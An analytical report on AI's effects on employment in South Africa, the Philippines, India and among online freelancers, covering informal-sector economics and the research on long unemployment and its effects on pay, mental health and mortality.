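The study's main finding is that AI currently supports South African workers more than it replaces them. This finding relies on accounts from employers and officials, who both have reasons to be optimistic. The study also reports that few firms in either industry use AI widely yet, so the finding can't show much about what will happen when they do. *AI drives rise of hybrid entry-level roles in SA* (Malinga, 2026) reports that, according to the same research, more than 40% of outsourcing tasks are already technically automatable.

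In the scenarios, the result also depends heavily on how well South Africa prepares. Good training could help Cape Town win contracts from Manila, but it can't make a British retailer keep paying people to answer questions that its own software answers well. A third possibility, in which South Africa does everything right and foreign clients still need fewer people, deserves as much attention as the other two.

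### Can the Philippines grow while the world total shrinks?

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Employment in contact centres and business process management grew by roughly 60,000, or 3.7%, to 1.68 million, according to the industry's trade body. Yet global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs, an American workforce-data company. Before 2024, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since the series began in 2009. It has now fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, most steeply in the latest.

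Both can be true if the Philippines is gaining a larger share of a shrinking total. The World Bank case study puts Philippine contact centres at 1.6 million workers and about 40% of the world's customer-service workforce, presumably counting only outsourced work. That would make the total about 4 million, and a 5.3% fall would be about 212,000 jobs. If the Philippines added 60,000 jobs a year over the two and a half years after the peak, other countries must have lost about 360,000 of their 2.4 million, or 15%.

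That is a steep but possible fall. It would be smaller if Revelio's figures include call centres that companies run for themselves. If the world total were 10 million, for example, other countries would have lost about 8%.

Revelio finds that the decline began in rich countries, which fits this explanation. But since ChatGPT's release, call-centre employment has also stalled or fallen in middle-income countries, while other office jobs there have kept growing. Before the release, the two had moved together. For the explanation to hold, South Africa and the Philippines would have to be doing better than most of their competitors, as well as taking work from richer countries.

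Some of the disagreement may come from the sources. BPESA and its Philippine counterpart exist to promote the industry, so they have more reason to publicise new centres than closures. Revelio bases its estimates largely on online professional profiles, which many call-centre agents in poorer countries may not have or keep up to date. Neither source is as reliable as payroll records. The direction of Revelio's series is probably right, since its coverage would have had to change suddenly in 2024 to create a false decline, but the 5.3% figure could easily be wrong.

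Hiring can also fall while a workforce grows, if fewer workers leave. Suppose a centre has 1,000 agents, loses 40% of them each year and grows by 3.7%. It has to hire 437 people. If it loses only 30%, it can grow just as fast with 337 hires, 23% fewer. Call centres in the Philippines use AI to train agents faster and reduce turnover, according to the World Bank. Lower turnover benefits current agents but leaves fewer openings for people looking for work.

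According to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, no one has published the figures by age that would show whether this is happening in Philippine outsourcing. Two-thirds of Philippine firms exporting digital services said they were using AI, and a quarter had noticed a change in the structure of their jobs.

The trade body has also lowered its expectations for jobs. It once aimed for 2.5 million by 2028, which would now require growth of about 9.6% a year. Its new best case is 2.14 million, which would require about 4% a year. Punongbayan thinks the cut looks partly like a correction of an over-ambitious target. About three-quarters of the industry's clients are in the United States. He warns that American proposals to discourage companies from using foreign call centres could delay expansion, and that researchers might mistake the delay for an effect of AI.

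### India's software firms

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). In the year to March 2026, their combined headcount fell by 6,981, mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) cut 23,460 people, according to the analyst firm HFS Research. Over the eighteen months, the five companies had a net gain of about 9,000 employees, less than 1% of a combined workforce of more than a million.

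The figures for three of the companies show who got the new jobs.

| Company | Staff on 30 September 2026 | Change since March | Graduates who joined | Change excluding those graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +13,537 | about 24,000 | about −10,500 |
| Infosys | 332,542 | about +4,500 | about 8,000 | about −3,500 |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +3,158 | 7,192 | about −4,000 |

The TCS figures come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), the Infosys total from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), and the HCLTech figures from IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

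All three companies hired more new graduates than they added staff overall. This fits poorly with the crisis view, which predicts that junior hiring will be cut first. But companies that recruit mainly from universities always show this pattern to some degree, because people leave at every level and graduates replace them, so the table alone is not evidence of AI's effect.

But Neeti Sharma, who heads the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, sees the same pattern in layoffs. She says companies are dismissing more people than they replace, particularly those with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, and that AI is reducing the need for this routine work. Hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing at about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%. A graduate costs much less than a tester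 with ten years' experience, and may now be able to do much of the same work with AI.

Graduates' prospects are still not especially good. Wipro, another of the five, had hired only 1,000 from campuses by October, though it hopes to match the previous year's 7,500 by March. Some graduates with offers have waited so long to start that one of them built a website to track delays and withdrawn offers. The president of Nasscom, the industry's trade body, agreed in February that campus hiring had fallen overall. *India’s IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026), by the staffing firm HAN Digital, forecast that the wider industry would add over 26% fewer people between April and September than a year earlier, even as its largest companies recovered.

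India's technology industry as a whole is selling more but hiring slowly. Nasscom expected revenue to grow by 6.1% in the year to March 2026, according to its release *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). It expected the workforce to grow by only 2.3%, or 135,000 people, Business Standard reported. These forecasts mildly support Ohnsorge's argument that firms using AI will grow and hire, but each extra sale now adds fewer jobs.

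Comparable headcounts of software developers in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria don't seem to exist. The nearest figure is for Africa's whole outsourcing industry, which employs over 1 million people, according to the Mastercard Foundation's *40% Of Tasks In Africa’s Growing Tech Outsourcing Sector May Be Affected*. About 44% of them work in customer service, where half of the tasks are at risk of automation. Developers are probably a small minority, but those at South African outsourcing firms earned R20,197 to R31,700 a month in the 2024 salary survey, roughly three to four times as much as customer-service agents.

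### Online freelancers

Freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr have even less protection than call-centre workers, because a client who can do the work with AI doesn't post the next job.

The best-known evidence is from soon after ChatGPT's release. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that within eight months, posts on a leading freelancing platform for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after AI image generators appeared. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost jobs and earnings. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises these studies.

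The 21% fall is early evidence from the first half of 2023, when clients had a chatbot that could draft an article or a short piece of code but couldn't build and test a whole program. As with the South Asian job adverts, the fall is also relative, and was measured while technology companies were cutting back for other reasons. But a quick effect is more believable here, because freelance clients can change their habits faster than large employers.

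For his own study, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 25 of them students, between May and August 2025 about their work in design, software, marketing and writing. Twenty-one used generative AI. Sixteen, including 13 who used it, said it was replacing freelance work, but 11 of those 16 thought it was mainly replacing other people, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or workers in other fields.

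Several described falling prices. One said that freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, and that people now charged one to three. He blamed first the inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, then design templates and AI. Another said that clients offered her less because they could use AI themselves, even though they hadn't used it for the job and might not have done the job well with it.

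Hasan calls this the "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but so do competitors and clients, and the price of the work falls. A designer who used to sell 20 logos a month at $5 each earned $100. At $2 each, she has to sell 50 to earn the same. AI may let her make 50 in the same time, but she still needs clients to order that many.

The interviews can't show how common this is. Hasan found participants through personal networks and Facebook groups, and only three participants directly described pressure on prices. None said their own use of AI had lowered their pay per job. Hasan suggests checking this with platform data by tracking prices for the same kind of task and the share of jobs that go to new accounts.

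### What happens to beginners when the easy work goes first

Routine calls are the easiest for AI to take over. Ravindran and colleagues list password resets, order queries, appointment confirmations and payment reminders as work that cheap voice AI increasingly does in India. New agents can handle these same calls in their first week.

Suppose a centre gets 60 simple calls of three minutes for every 40 difficult ones of ten minutes. If AI handles all the simple calls, agents lose 60% of their calls but only 31% of their working time. The centre could restore all the lost jobs by attracting 45% more business, but new recruits would still have no easy calls to learn on.

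South African call centres are already adapting to this. Harambee and Bridgespan's staff describe a call-centre agent who uses an AI tool to suggest responses and help write notes. The agent's training now covers basic checks less and judgement and empathy more. That may work well, because inexperienced workers gained the most from AI in the study of customer support that Punongbayan cites. A beginner with good software might manage calls that once needed a year's practice. But employers who believe that only difficult calls are left may prefer experienced workers, and the researchers worry that employers will raise their requirements faster than training can adapt.

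In software, one of Hasan's interviewees said that clients now often build 60 to 70% of a project with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. A beginner might once have learned the trade by writing that first part. Large Indian companies can still hire and train thousands of graduates because they have enough work to spread the cost, but a student in Dhaka or Nairobi looking for a first paid project has no employer to train them.

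Call-centre work has rarely led to better jobs. Well before generative AI, The Conversation's *Most call centre jobs are a dead end for South Africa’s youth* described South African agents as stuck in badly paid jobs with little chance of promotion. Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8% of former call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. If AI replaced call-centre jobs, the larger loss for most young South Africans would be a first wage and the year of work experience that other employers ask for.

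## Where displaced workers go when other jobs are scarce

Workers displaced by technology can find other work without keeping another jobseeker out of a job if there is spare demand for labour, meaning jobs that employers are struggling to fill or would create if more people applied. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 60 people looking for work. If AI displaces 20 clerks, all of them can take jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. If 400 people were already looking, employers would have filled every vacancy anyway. The 20 clerks may still find jobs, perhaps quickly because they have experience, but then 20 other people miss out.

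Harambee's *Breaking Barriers* (2026) reports that 84% of 753 people placed in South African outsourcing jobs between 2023 and 2025 were in formal work when surveyed. That is encouraging for people with call-centre experience, though some were presumably still in the same job. But because the survey followed only the people who were placed, it is weak evidence of whether the country has room for more workers. Those who found new jobs may have taken openings that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

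In theory, firms hire more people when wages are lower. The South African evidence is mixed. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Jobs Crisis*, neither a tax incentive for hiring nor minimum wages in particular industries had much effect on employment. The article asks whether the surplus workers would all find jobs even at half the current wage.

Growth also creates demand for workers, but slowly. Asmal, Bhorat and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Supply-Side Economics of a Good Type* that 1% more output came with 0.38% more jobs in South Africa in the 2010s, but only 0.14% from 1990 to 2020. If AI removed 4.5% of jobs, the World Bank's average for poorer countries, replacing them would take about 12% more output at the first rate and about 32% at the second. SAnews reported that South Africa's economy shrank by 0.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

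### The Harris–Todaro model

People who can't find a formal job can keep looking for one or take informal work. The classic model of that choice comes from Harris and Todaro's *Migration, Unemployment and Development* (1970). It argues that people kept moving to African cities that already had high unemployment because a city job paid so much more than farming that even a modest chance of getting one was worth the move.

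In the model, a politically set minimum keeps the formal wage above the market level, and employers pick workers at random from everyone competing for formal jobs. More people join the queue until the average reward for queueing equals what they could earn outside it:

formal wage × (formal jobs ÷ people competing for them) = outside earnings

The people competing for the jobs include those who currently hold them. Outside work meant farming in the original model, but the same reasoning applies to informal work in a city.

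Suppose there are 1,000 formal jobs, each paying 1.5 times what people earn outside the formal sector. People join the competition for these jobs until there are 1,500 of them, because a two-thirds chance of earning 1.5 is worth 1 on average, the same as working outside. That leaves 500 people, or 33% of those competing, unemployed. The table shows what happens if AI then removes 100 of the formal jobs.

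| | Formal jobs | People competing | Unemployed | Share of queue unemployed | Moved to informal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 33% | – |
| Informal work open, earnings there unchanged | 900 | 1,350 | 450 | 33% | 150 |
| Informal work open, earnings there fall by 5% | 900 | 1,421 | 521 | 37% | 79 |
| Informal work closed | 900 | 1,500 | 600 | 40% | 0 |

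If anyone can take up informal work and it pays as much as before, losing 100 good jobs leaves the unemployment rate unchanged and reduces the number of unemployed people by 50. In total, 150 people move to informal work, more than the number of jobs lost, because some people who were already unemployed also stop queueing for good jobs when their odds of getting one worsen.

Constant outside earnings are a strong assumption. In Harris and Todaro's own model, each extra farm worker adds less output than the one before, so outside earnings fall as more people move into farming. Street trading probably works similarly, since ten more fruit sellers at a taxi rank mostly share the same customers. Queueing for a job then becomes relatively more attractive, and unemployment rises somewhat.

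These percentages leave out people already in informal work, but official unemployment rates count them in the labour force. If there were initially 1,000 of them, the official rate would start at 20%, then fall to 18% if informal work were open at unchanged pay or rise to 24% if it were closed.

The model also works in reverse, so 100 extra formal jobs would attract 150 people and leave 50 more unemployed. South Africa's third quarter of 2026 looked a little like this. Formal employment grew by 268,000 and unemployment by 97,000, while the informal sector lost 98,000 workers. Private households, which employ domestic workers and gardeners, lost another 68,000, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). But one quarter of a noisy survey is weak evidence, and these totals don't show who moved where.

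A better test compares unemployment with the pay gap. In the model, unemployed people's share of the queue, which also includes formal workers, equals the percentage by which informal pay falls short of formal pay. *Diagnosing South Africa's High Unemployment and Low Informality* (Shah 2022) estimates that gap at about 50%. With 12.3 million formal workers and 8.6 million unemployed people, the actual share was 41% in the third quarter, or 50% if the 3.7 million discouraged jobseekers are counted as unemployed. The match is probably partly luck, because an earlier study that Shah cites put the gap at 62% for informal employees and 30% for the self-employed, and the model could have predicted almost any share in that range.

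The lottery is the least realistic part. If employers regularly picked workers at random, unemployment would be spread among more people, but about four in five unemployed South Africans have been looking for work for a year or more. *Life Earnings and Rural-Urban Migration* also raises the question of why the losers don't go home. In South Africa, this is partly because many have little to go back to. Only about 2% of adults worked in agriculture in 2019, while Shah would expect 13% at the country's income level. Apartheid governments had taken land from African farmers, moved people to less productive areas and limited how much livestock they could keep.

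### South Africa's small informal sector

Asmal and colleagues divide the labour force into wage workers, informal workers (here, roughly the self-employed) and the unemployed. In the average middle-income country, 45% are wage workers, 45% are informal workers and 10% are unemployed. In South Africa, the shares are 50%, 16% and 34%. South Africa has a slightly larger share of wage workers than average, but about two-thirds of the people in its labour force without a wage job are unemployed, compared with less than a fifth in the average middle-income country.

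This is why the same job losses from AI could lead to informal work in India or Kenya but unemployment in South Africa. India and Kenya are closer to the table rows where informal work is open to displaced workers. South Africa is closer to the last row, although its informal sector is not completely closed.

Asmal and colleagues calculate that 18% of South African adults do informal work, compared with the 26% expected at the country's income level. With that expected share, they estimate, unemployment in 2019 would have been about 7% instead of 26%. The extra informal work doesn't seem to explain all of that fall, because moving 8% of adults from unemployment to informal work would have reduced the rate only to about 12%, on the paper's rounded figures. Low informality also doesn't always mean high unemployment. Argentina and Türkiye, for example, have smaller shares of adults in informal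 work than South Africa, at 17% and 13%.

Surveys miss some informal work in South Africa, but probably not enough to explain its high unemployment. Stats SA does not count subsistence farmers as employed, and a 2010 survey by FinMark Trust, a research organisation, found 5.7 million small-business owners, while official sources implied about 2.3 million. Shah added the missing farmers and businesses using generous assumptions and still found unusually high unemployment. A survey of formal firms also suggests that the informal sector is small. Only 4% of those in South Africa called informal competitors a major constraint, compared with 37% in the rest of sub-Saharan Africa.

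The shortage is greatest in retail and hospitality. Mexico has similar income and a similar share of adults in formal jobs, but many more street vendors, food stalls and small informal shops.

Shah found little support for the popular explanation that welfare grants let people wait for better jobs. The grants a household received had no significant link to the lowest wage its unemployed members said they would accept. Kingdon and Knight (2001), in *Unemployment in South Africa*, also found little sign that people chose unemployment. The unemployed were much worse off, and less satisfied with their lives, than they would have been in informal work. This counts against the idea that waiting is comfortable, but it doesn't rule out Harris and Todaro's explanation, because people who hold out for a better job and don't get one would also be worse off.

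Crime seems to explain only a small part of South Africa's low self-employment, although informal traders often complain about it. Latin American countries with similar crime rates have more informal work, and a study of South African municipalities found that 1% more robbery and burglary reduced self-employment by less than 0.015 percentage points. If that effect is proportional, halving both crimes would raise self-employment by at most 0.75 points. That would be a useful gain when only 4% of adults work for themselves without employees, but it is small compared with the gap between that 4% and the roughly 20% predicted by Shah's comparison with other countries.

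City rules are a more plausible cause. A 1991 law made street trading much freer, but a 1993 amendment let municipalities restrict it again, and traders who break the by-laws can be fined or jailed. Cape Town provides 5,500 trading bays, and traders must apply online, pass an interview and attend a course to get a permit. In GroundUp's *How informal businesses are reduced to rubble*, David Jeffery, a researcher for the ANC in Parliament writing in a personal capacity, describes an unlicensed barber who works from a shipping container because thieves would take equipment from anything flimsier. The city allows only structures that are easy to remove, and it doesn't license hairdressers.

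Jeffery acknowledges that officials rarely enforce these rules, and Cape Town officials estimate that about 8,000 people trade outside the official bays. The threat of enforcement may still discourage people from investing in a business. In 2013 Johannesburg evicted more than 6,000 street traders before a court reversed the action. But city by-laws can't explain why informal work is also scarce in the countryside, so Shah thinks they account for only part of the gap.

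Distance is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Commuting cost South African workers about 17% of their take-home pay in 2010, or 57% if the value of their time is included. For the poorest fifth, the full cost was more than 80%. Yet informal self-employment was higher in districts with higher transport costs, presumably because people there worked near home when they couldn't reach a formal job. Shah suggests that distance may instead hold back the better-paid kinds of informal work. Traders also have fewer customers in thinly populated townships.

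Demmou and Kergozou, writing for the OECD, likewise point to regulation, transport and urban planning. *Formal-Informal Economy Linkages and Unemployment in South Africa* places more emphasis on competition from formal firms. In its simulations, freer trade creates formal jobs and helps informal traders, who can resell the goods, but hurts informal producers. None of this research establishes how much each barrier contributes.

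South Africa's lack of better-paid informal work matters most for people displaced by AI. In the study Shah cites, informal self-employed people earned 11% more than formal employees in Brazil and 13% more in Mexico, but 30% less in South Africa. A bookkeeper who loses her job might do nearly as well working for herself in Mexico, but probably not in South Africa, even though she would have more education and perhaps more savings than most people who try it there.

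### A model of cheaper AI

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* models what happens when the price of AI falls in a typical Latin American economy, where half of workers are informal. Formal firms use machinery, workers and imported AI to make goods that can be sold abroad. Informal firms use only labour and sell locally, with each extra worker adding less output than the one before. In the model, workers move freely between the two, so both pay the same wage and nobody is unemployed. Workers displaced from formal firms therefore move into informal work.

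The result depends mainly on how easily AI can replace formal workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use 1.5% more AI per worker when the elasticity is 1.5, and 0.8% more when it is 0.8.

Cheaper AI lets formal firms produce the same output with fewer workers, but it also lowers their costs, so they produce more and invest in more machinery, which raises their need for workers. In the main version of the model, formal employment grows if the elasticity of substitution is below about 1.35 and shrinks if it is higher. This turning point is above 1, the value expected from firms' substitution alone, because the extra investment and spending protect some jobs.

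The turning point depends on how consumers choose between formal and informal goods. If they switch readily between the two, it rises to about 1.88. If they tend to buy the two together, growth in formal output also raises demand for informal goods, so informal firms need more workers. That pushes up wages throughout the economy, and formal employment can shrink even when AI is a fairly poor substitute for workers.

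All the effects are tiny. After a 1% fall in the price of AI, the cumulative change in formal employment over 20 quarters is a fall of roughly 0.01% with an elasticity of 1.5, or a rise of 0.09% with an elasticity of 0.8. This is partly because the price cut is small and temporary, fading by about a tenth each quarter. A large, permanent price cut could have much bigger effects, but the model describes only small changes around a stable economy.

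Informal employment rises in both cases, but it rises more when AI complements formal workers, because people with higher incomes buy more from informal sellers. A rise in informal work therefore does not always mean that workers have been displaced. The paper's welfare figures are harder to follow because, with an elasticity of 0.8, they show informal earnings contributing negatively even though informal employment and wages both rise.

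The biggest weakness is that nobody has directly estimated the elasticity for AI in Latin America. The paper's plausible range, inferred from exposure indices, is 0.8 to 1.6, which includes the turning point of 1.35. The model therefore can't predict whether cheaper AI will create or destroy formal jobs, though it shows what researchers need to measure.

The single wage is also unrealistic. It implies that a bank clerk can become a street vendor without a pay cut, whereas Harris and Todaro's model depends on a large gap between formal and informal pay. The assumption of no unemployment is a worse problem for South Africa. If AI replaces formal workers there, many of the people who move into informal work in the single-wage model would probably have no work at all.

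### How graduates can push out people with less schooling

In Harris and Todaro's model, employers choose applicants at random, but many real employers prefer applicants with more education. Graduates who lose professional jobs can therefore take jobs that would have gone to people with matric, who may in turn take jobs from people without it.

Suppose AI removes 100 graduate jobs and no new ones appear. Sixty of the graduates take clerical jobs that would have gone to people with matric, and 50 of those people then take shop or cleaning jobs that would have gone to people without matric. Unemployment still rises by 100 people, but only 40 of them are graduates. Ten have only matric, and the other 50 have no matric and missed out on jobs that AI could not have done.

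In South Africa this chain may often start lower down, because people with matric hold about half of the most automatable office jobs. People without matric already have few openings, since only 5% of online job adverts accept them, according to Harambee. Among young people, 32% of those with tertiary education are NEET, compared with 50% of those with matric and 81% of those without. These figures are consistent with better-educated applicants pushing others out, but they don't prove it, since some jobs really need the schooling.

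Education doesn't fully determine who has a job, either. Shah used age, schooling, race, sex and location, among other things, to predict each person's chance of having a job, and found that many employed and unemployed people had similar predicted chances. Luck and personal contacts may matter a great deal. If so, some people without matric would keep their jobs.

If displaced graduates often push less educated workers out of jobs, AI's effects will be harder to measure. Unemployment would rise among both graduates and people who never finished school, so a study that compared the two groups on the assumption that AI affects only graduates would understate the damage or miss it entirely.

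### How many people depend on one wage

South Africa has about 1.5 working-age people without work for every worker. This ratio includes the unemployed and the 17.0 million people outside the labour force, but not children or pensioners. If AI removed 4.5% of jobs, about 756,000, and each of those workers supported the average number of people, about 1.15 million other working-age adults would lose at least part of their support.

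Households vary widely around the average. Shah found that more than 30% of South African households had no working adult and lived mainly on government grants and other income that did not come from work. In 2017, about 46% of people lived in a household where nobody worked or at least one adult was unemployed, counting adults who had given up looking for work as unemployed. About 26% of people in these households were in extreme poverty, compared with 9.8% of people in households that had a worker and no unemployed adults.

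How much harm a job loss does therefore depends on who else in the household earns, as well as on any lasting effects on the worker. A couple with two salaries can cut back when one of them loses a job. If a clerk's R8,000 a month is the only wage supporting five people, losing it cuts each person's share from R1,600 to nothing. Informal work at half the pay would restore R800 each. Child support grants and old-age pensions would continue, because they don't depend on having a job, but a household with no pensioners and nobody under 18 gets neither.

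Wages also help pay for other people's job searches. Harris and Todaro noted that African city workers sent much of their pay to relatives in the countryside, and that rural relatives often supported unemployed migrants. In South Africa, a sister's salary may pay for the taxi fares and mobile data her unemployed brother needs to apply for jobs. If she loses her job, he may have to stop looking, and she would then replace him in the official count of the unemployed.

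## What long unemployment does to people and households

Losing a wage hurts a household immediately, and long unemployment may also do lasting damage to a person's health, pay and chances of being hired. This damage is hard to measure because people in poor health lose their jobs more often and take longer to find new ones. Researchers call this problem selection. To separate it from real harm, they study job losses that had little to do with the individual worker, such as factory closures, and send employers invented applications that differ only in how long the applicant has been out of work.

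### How long South Africans go without work

Figures reported by Creamer Media imply that the number of South Africans who had been looking for work for a year or more rose from about 3.5 million in late 2015 to 6.2 million in late 2025, when they made up about four-fifths of the unemployed. The number out of work for less than a year fell slightly, from about 1.7 million to 1.6 million.

The share of people who search for a year after losing a job can be much lower than the four-in-five share among the unemployed, because people with long spells build up in the total while others come and go. Suppose ten people become unemployed each month, nine find work after a month, and the tenth takes five years. At any time 69 people would be unemployed, and 48 of them, or 70%, would have been looking for at least a year. A clerk with ten years' experience who loses a job to AI may therefore do much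 better than the national figure suggests.

Young people without experience are in a worse position. *A generation on hold* (De Lannoy, 2025), a University of Cape Town study, used Stats SA's surveys to profile people aged 15 to 24 who were not in employment, education or training (NEET). In the first quarter of 2025, 1.6 million of them were looking for work, and 73.8% of these had been looking for more than a year. About 1.3 million of the jobseekers (79.6%) had never had a job, compared with 70.3% in 2015. Those who had never worked had also been looking for longer than their predecessors.

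| Time spent looking for a first job | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year | 31% | 20% |
| One to three years | 38% | 34% |
| Three to five years | 20% | 23% |
| More than five years | 11% | 23% |

The number of people under 25 who had been looking for work for more than five years nearly tripled, from 102,000 to 297,000. They must have started looking as teenagers. But the surveys cover different people each time, so they can't show how many of those searching in one year eventually found work.

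De Lannoy also finds that young jobseekers with work experience had 84% lower odds of being long-term unemployed, and concludes that early experience protects against it. Some of this difference is automatic, because someone who lost a job three months ago can't have been looking for a year. Those who once found a job may also have had better contacts or lived closer to work. A short work placement would probably reduce the odds by much less than 84%.

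### Employers, skills and pay

The best evidence that a long gap itself puts employers off comes from *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo, 2013). The researchers sent about 12,000 invented CVs to about 3,000 job adverts in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. The jobs were in sales, customer service, administration and clerical work, much of which is now highly exposed to AI. Each unemployed applicant was given a random gap of one to 36 months, so those with long gaps were no worse in other respects.

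Employers responded to about 7% of applicants who had been out of work for one month and about 4% of those out for eight months, a fall of roughly 45%. At these rates, a person needs about 14 applications for each response after one month out of work and about 25 after eight months. Gaps longer than eight months made little further difference.

The penalty was smaller in cities with high unemployment, presumably because employers there knew that good workers could be out of work for a long time. In South Africa, where most unemployed people have a long gap, employers can infer even less about a worker from it. The penalty may therefore be small there, although jobs are much harder to get.

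Getting fewer interview invitations doesn't necessarily make people much less likely to find work. In *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, Jarosch and Pilossoph built a model that reproduces the fall in invitations and found only a modest effect on people's chances of finding work, because a lost interview matters only if it would have led to a job.

Skills may also fade without practice, but Kroft and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the main reason for the fall in responses. If it were, employers should penalise a long gap about as much in a weak job market as in a strong one. AI could make fading skills a bigger problem. A bookkeeper who spends two years out of work while offices reorganise around AI agents may return to find the job has changed.

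A lack of working contacts may also keep people unemployed, since people often hear about vacancies from someone who has a job. In 2024, about 36% of young South Africans not in employment, education or training (NEET) lived in a household without an employed adult, according to De Lannoy. But such households also tend to be poor and far from jobs, so the figure doesn't show how much the lack of contacts matters.

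The evidence that job loss reduces pay is clearer. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) used official records of every formal job in Brazil to compare workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who did not. Mass layoffs usually happen because a firm is in trouble, so they have little to do with any one worker's health or ability. Over the next four years, losing a job reduced earnings from formal work by up to 36% for men and 39% for women.

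Informal work offset only a small part of the loss, even though self-employed informal workers in Brazil earn more on average than formal employees, according to the research Shah reviewed. People who choose self-employment are probably better at it or have more capital than people pushed into it by a layoff.

Starting work in a slump can also reduce pay for years. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian university graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took about ten years to catch up. However, most of these graduates found jobs, unlike many South African school-leavers.

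### Mental health

The classic study of a community without work is Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel's 1933 account of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed during the Depression. The villagers had far more free time than before, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. Because the whole mill closed, the poor health of individual workers can't explain who lost their jobs. But there was no comparison village, and the families were extremely poor, so the study can't separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty.

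Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides money: structure to the day, regular activity, status, contact with people outside the family, and a part in a shared purpose. Critics replied that she gave too little weight to poverty. *Psychische Folgen von Arbeitsplatzverlust und Arbeitslosigkeit* (Paul, Zechmann and Moser, 2016), a German review of the field, finds support for both explanations.

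*Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were on average about half a standard deviation more distressed than employed people. If distress follows a bell curve, the typical unemployed person is more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed.

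Some of this gap is due to selection, because people who later lost their jobs were already more distressed than those who kept them, and distressed jobseekers took longer to find work. *Mental health affects future employment as job loss affects mental health* (Olesen, Butterworth and colleagues, 2013) found effects in both directions in Australia too. But in the studies that Paul and Moser combined, people's mental health worsened when they lost a job and improved when they found one. The effect was also only slightly weaker in studies of factory closures, where selection matters least. Unemployment therefore seems to cause most of the gap.

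A few good studies have found no link between unemployment and depression. The review *Preventing depression in high-income countries* includes an American study of 6,867 older adults that found no link between losing a job to a business closure and symptoms of depression. A Belgian study that followed people for eight years found that depression was linked to becoming poor but not to becoming unemployed. Both studies come from rich countries, where savings and benefits may reduce the harm of losing a job.

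Posel, Oyenubi and Kollamparambil (2021), in *Job loss and mental health during the COVID-19 lockdown*, studied 2,213 adults in South Africa who had been employed just before the 2020 lockdown. The government had closed most of the economy, so workers' own mental health is unlikely to have caused most of the job losses. People who still had a job in April were about five percentage points more likely to report no symptoms of depression a few months later. Having a job in June added another six points.

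People on paid leave did well despite not working, while unpaid leave gave no clear protection. This suggests that money, or the security that comes with it, mattered more than the daily routine Jahoda emphasised. However, the estimates for people on leave are imprecise, and a few months of lockdown may not resemble an ordinary year without work.

In Paul and Moser's data, distress rose steeply for about the first nine months of unemployment, then settled at a somewhat lower level in the second year, still well above that of employed people. Distress may rise again after about two and a half years, but few studies include anyone unemployed for that long. The evidence is therefore thin for many young South Africans looking for a first job, nearly half of whom have been searching for more than three years.

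Paul and Moser found that unemployment distressed manual workers more than office workers, which is mildly reassuring if AI mainly displaces office workers. Paul, Zechmann and Moser suggest that one reason is that an unemployed engineer can still think of herself as an engineer, and others can still respect her as one. A call-centre agent with matric has less of this protection and probably fewer savings.

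### Illness and death

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men who had been with their employers for a long time, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after displacement. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher than expected.

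These men had lost unusually good jobs, so the results may not hold for young or badly paid workers. The Brazilian study is a better guide to South Africa. Amorim and colleagues found that displacement raised men's chance of an emergency hospital stay by a third, or about one extra patient per 1,000 men each year. Their risk of dying over the next eight years was 23% higher. The damage appeared at all ages and all levels of income and education, whereas in the American research it was concentrated among older men with long service.

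Accidents and assaults accounted for about half of the harm in Brazil, and stress-related illnesses such as heart disease for much of the rest. South Africa also has a lot of violence, so displaced men there could face similar risks.

Brazilian women lost just as much income as men, but Amorim and colleagues found no clear effect on their health, so lost income can't fully explain the harm to men. Money does seem to matter for part of the harm, because temporary unemployment benefits reduced some of it, particularly hospital stays caused by accidents and violence among men over 35.

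### Does unemployment hurt less where it is common?

People who are out of work may feel less ashamed when many others around them are unemployed too. Clark (2003) tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, using data that followed the same people in Britain for seven years. Unemployed people reported higher well-being when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or others in their household were. The effect was much stronger for men.

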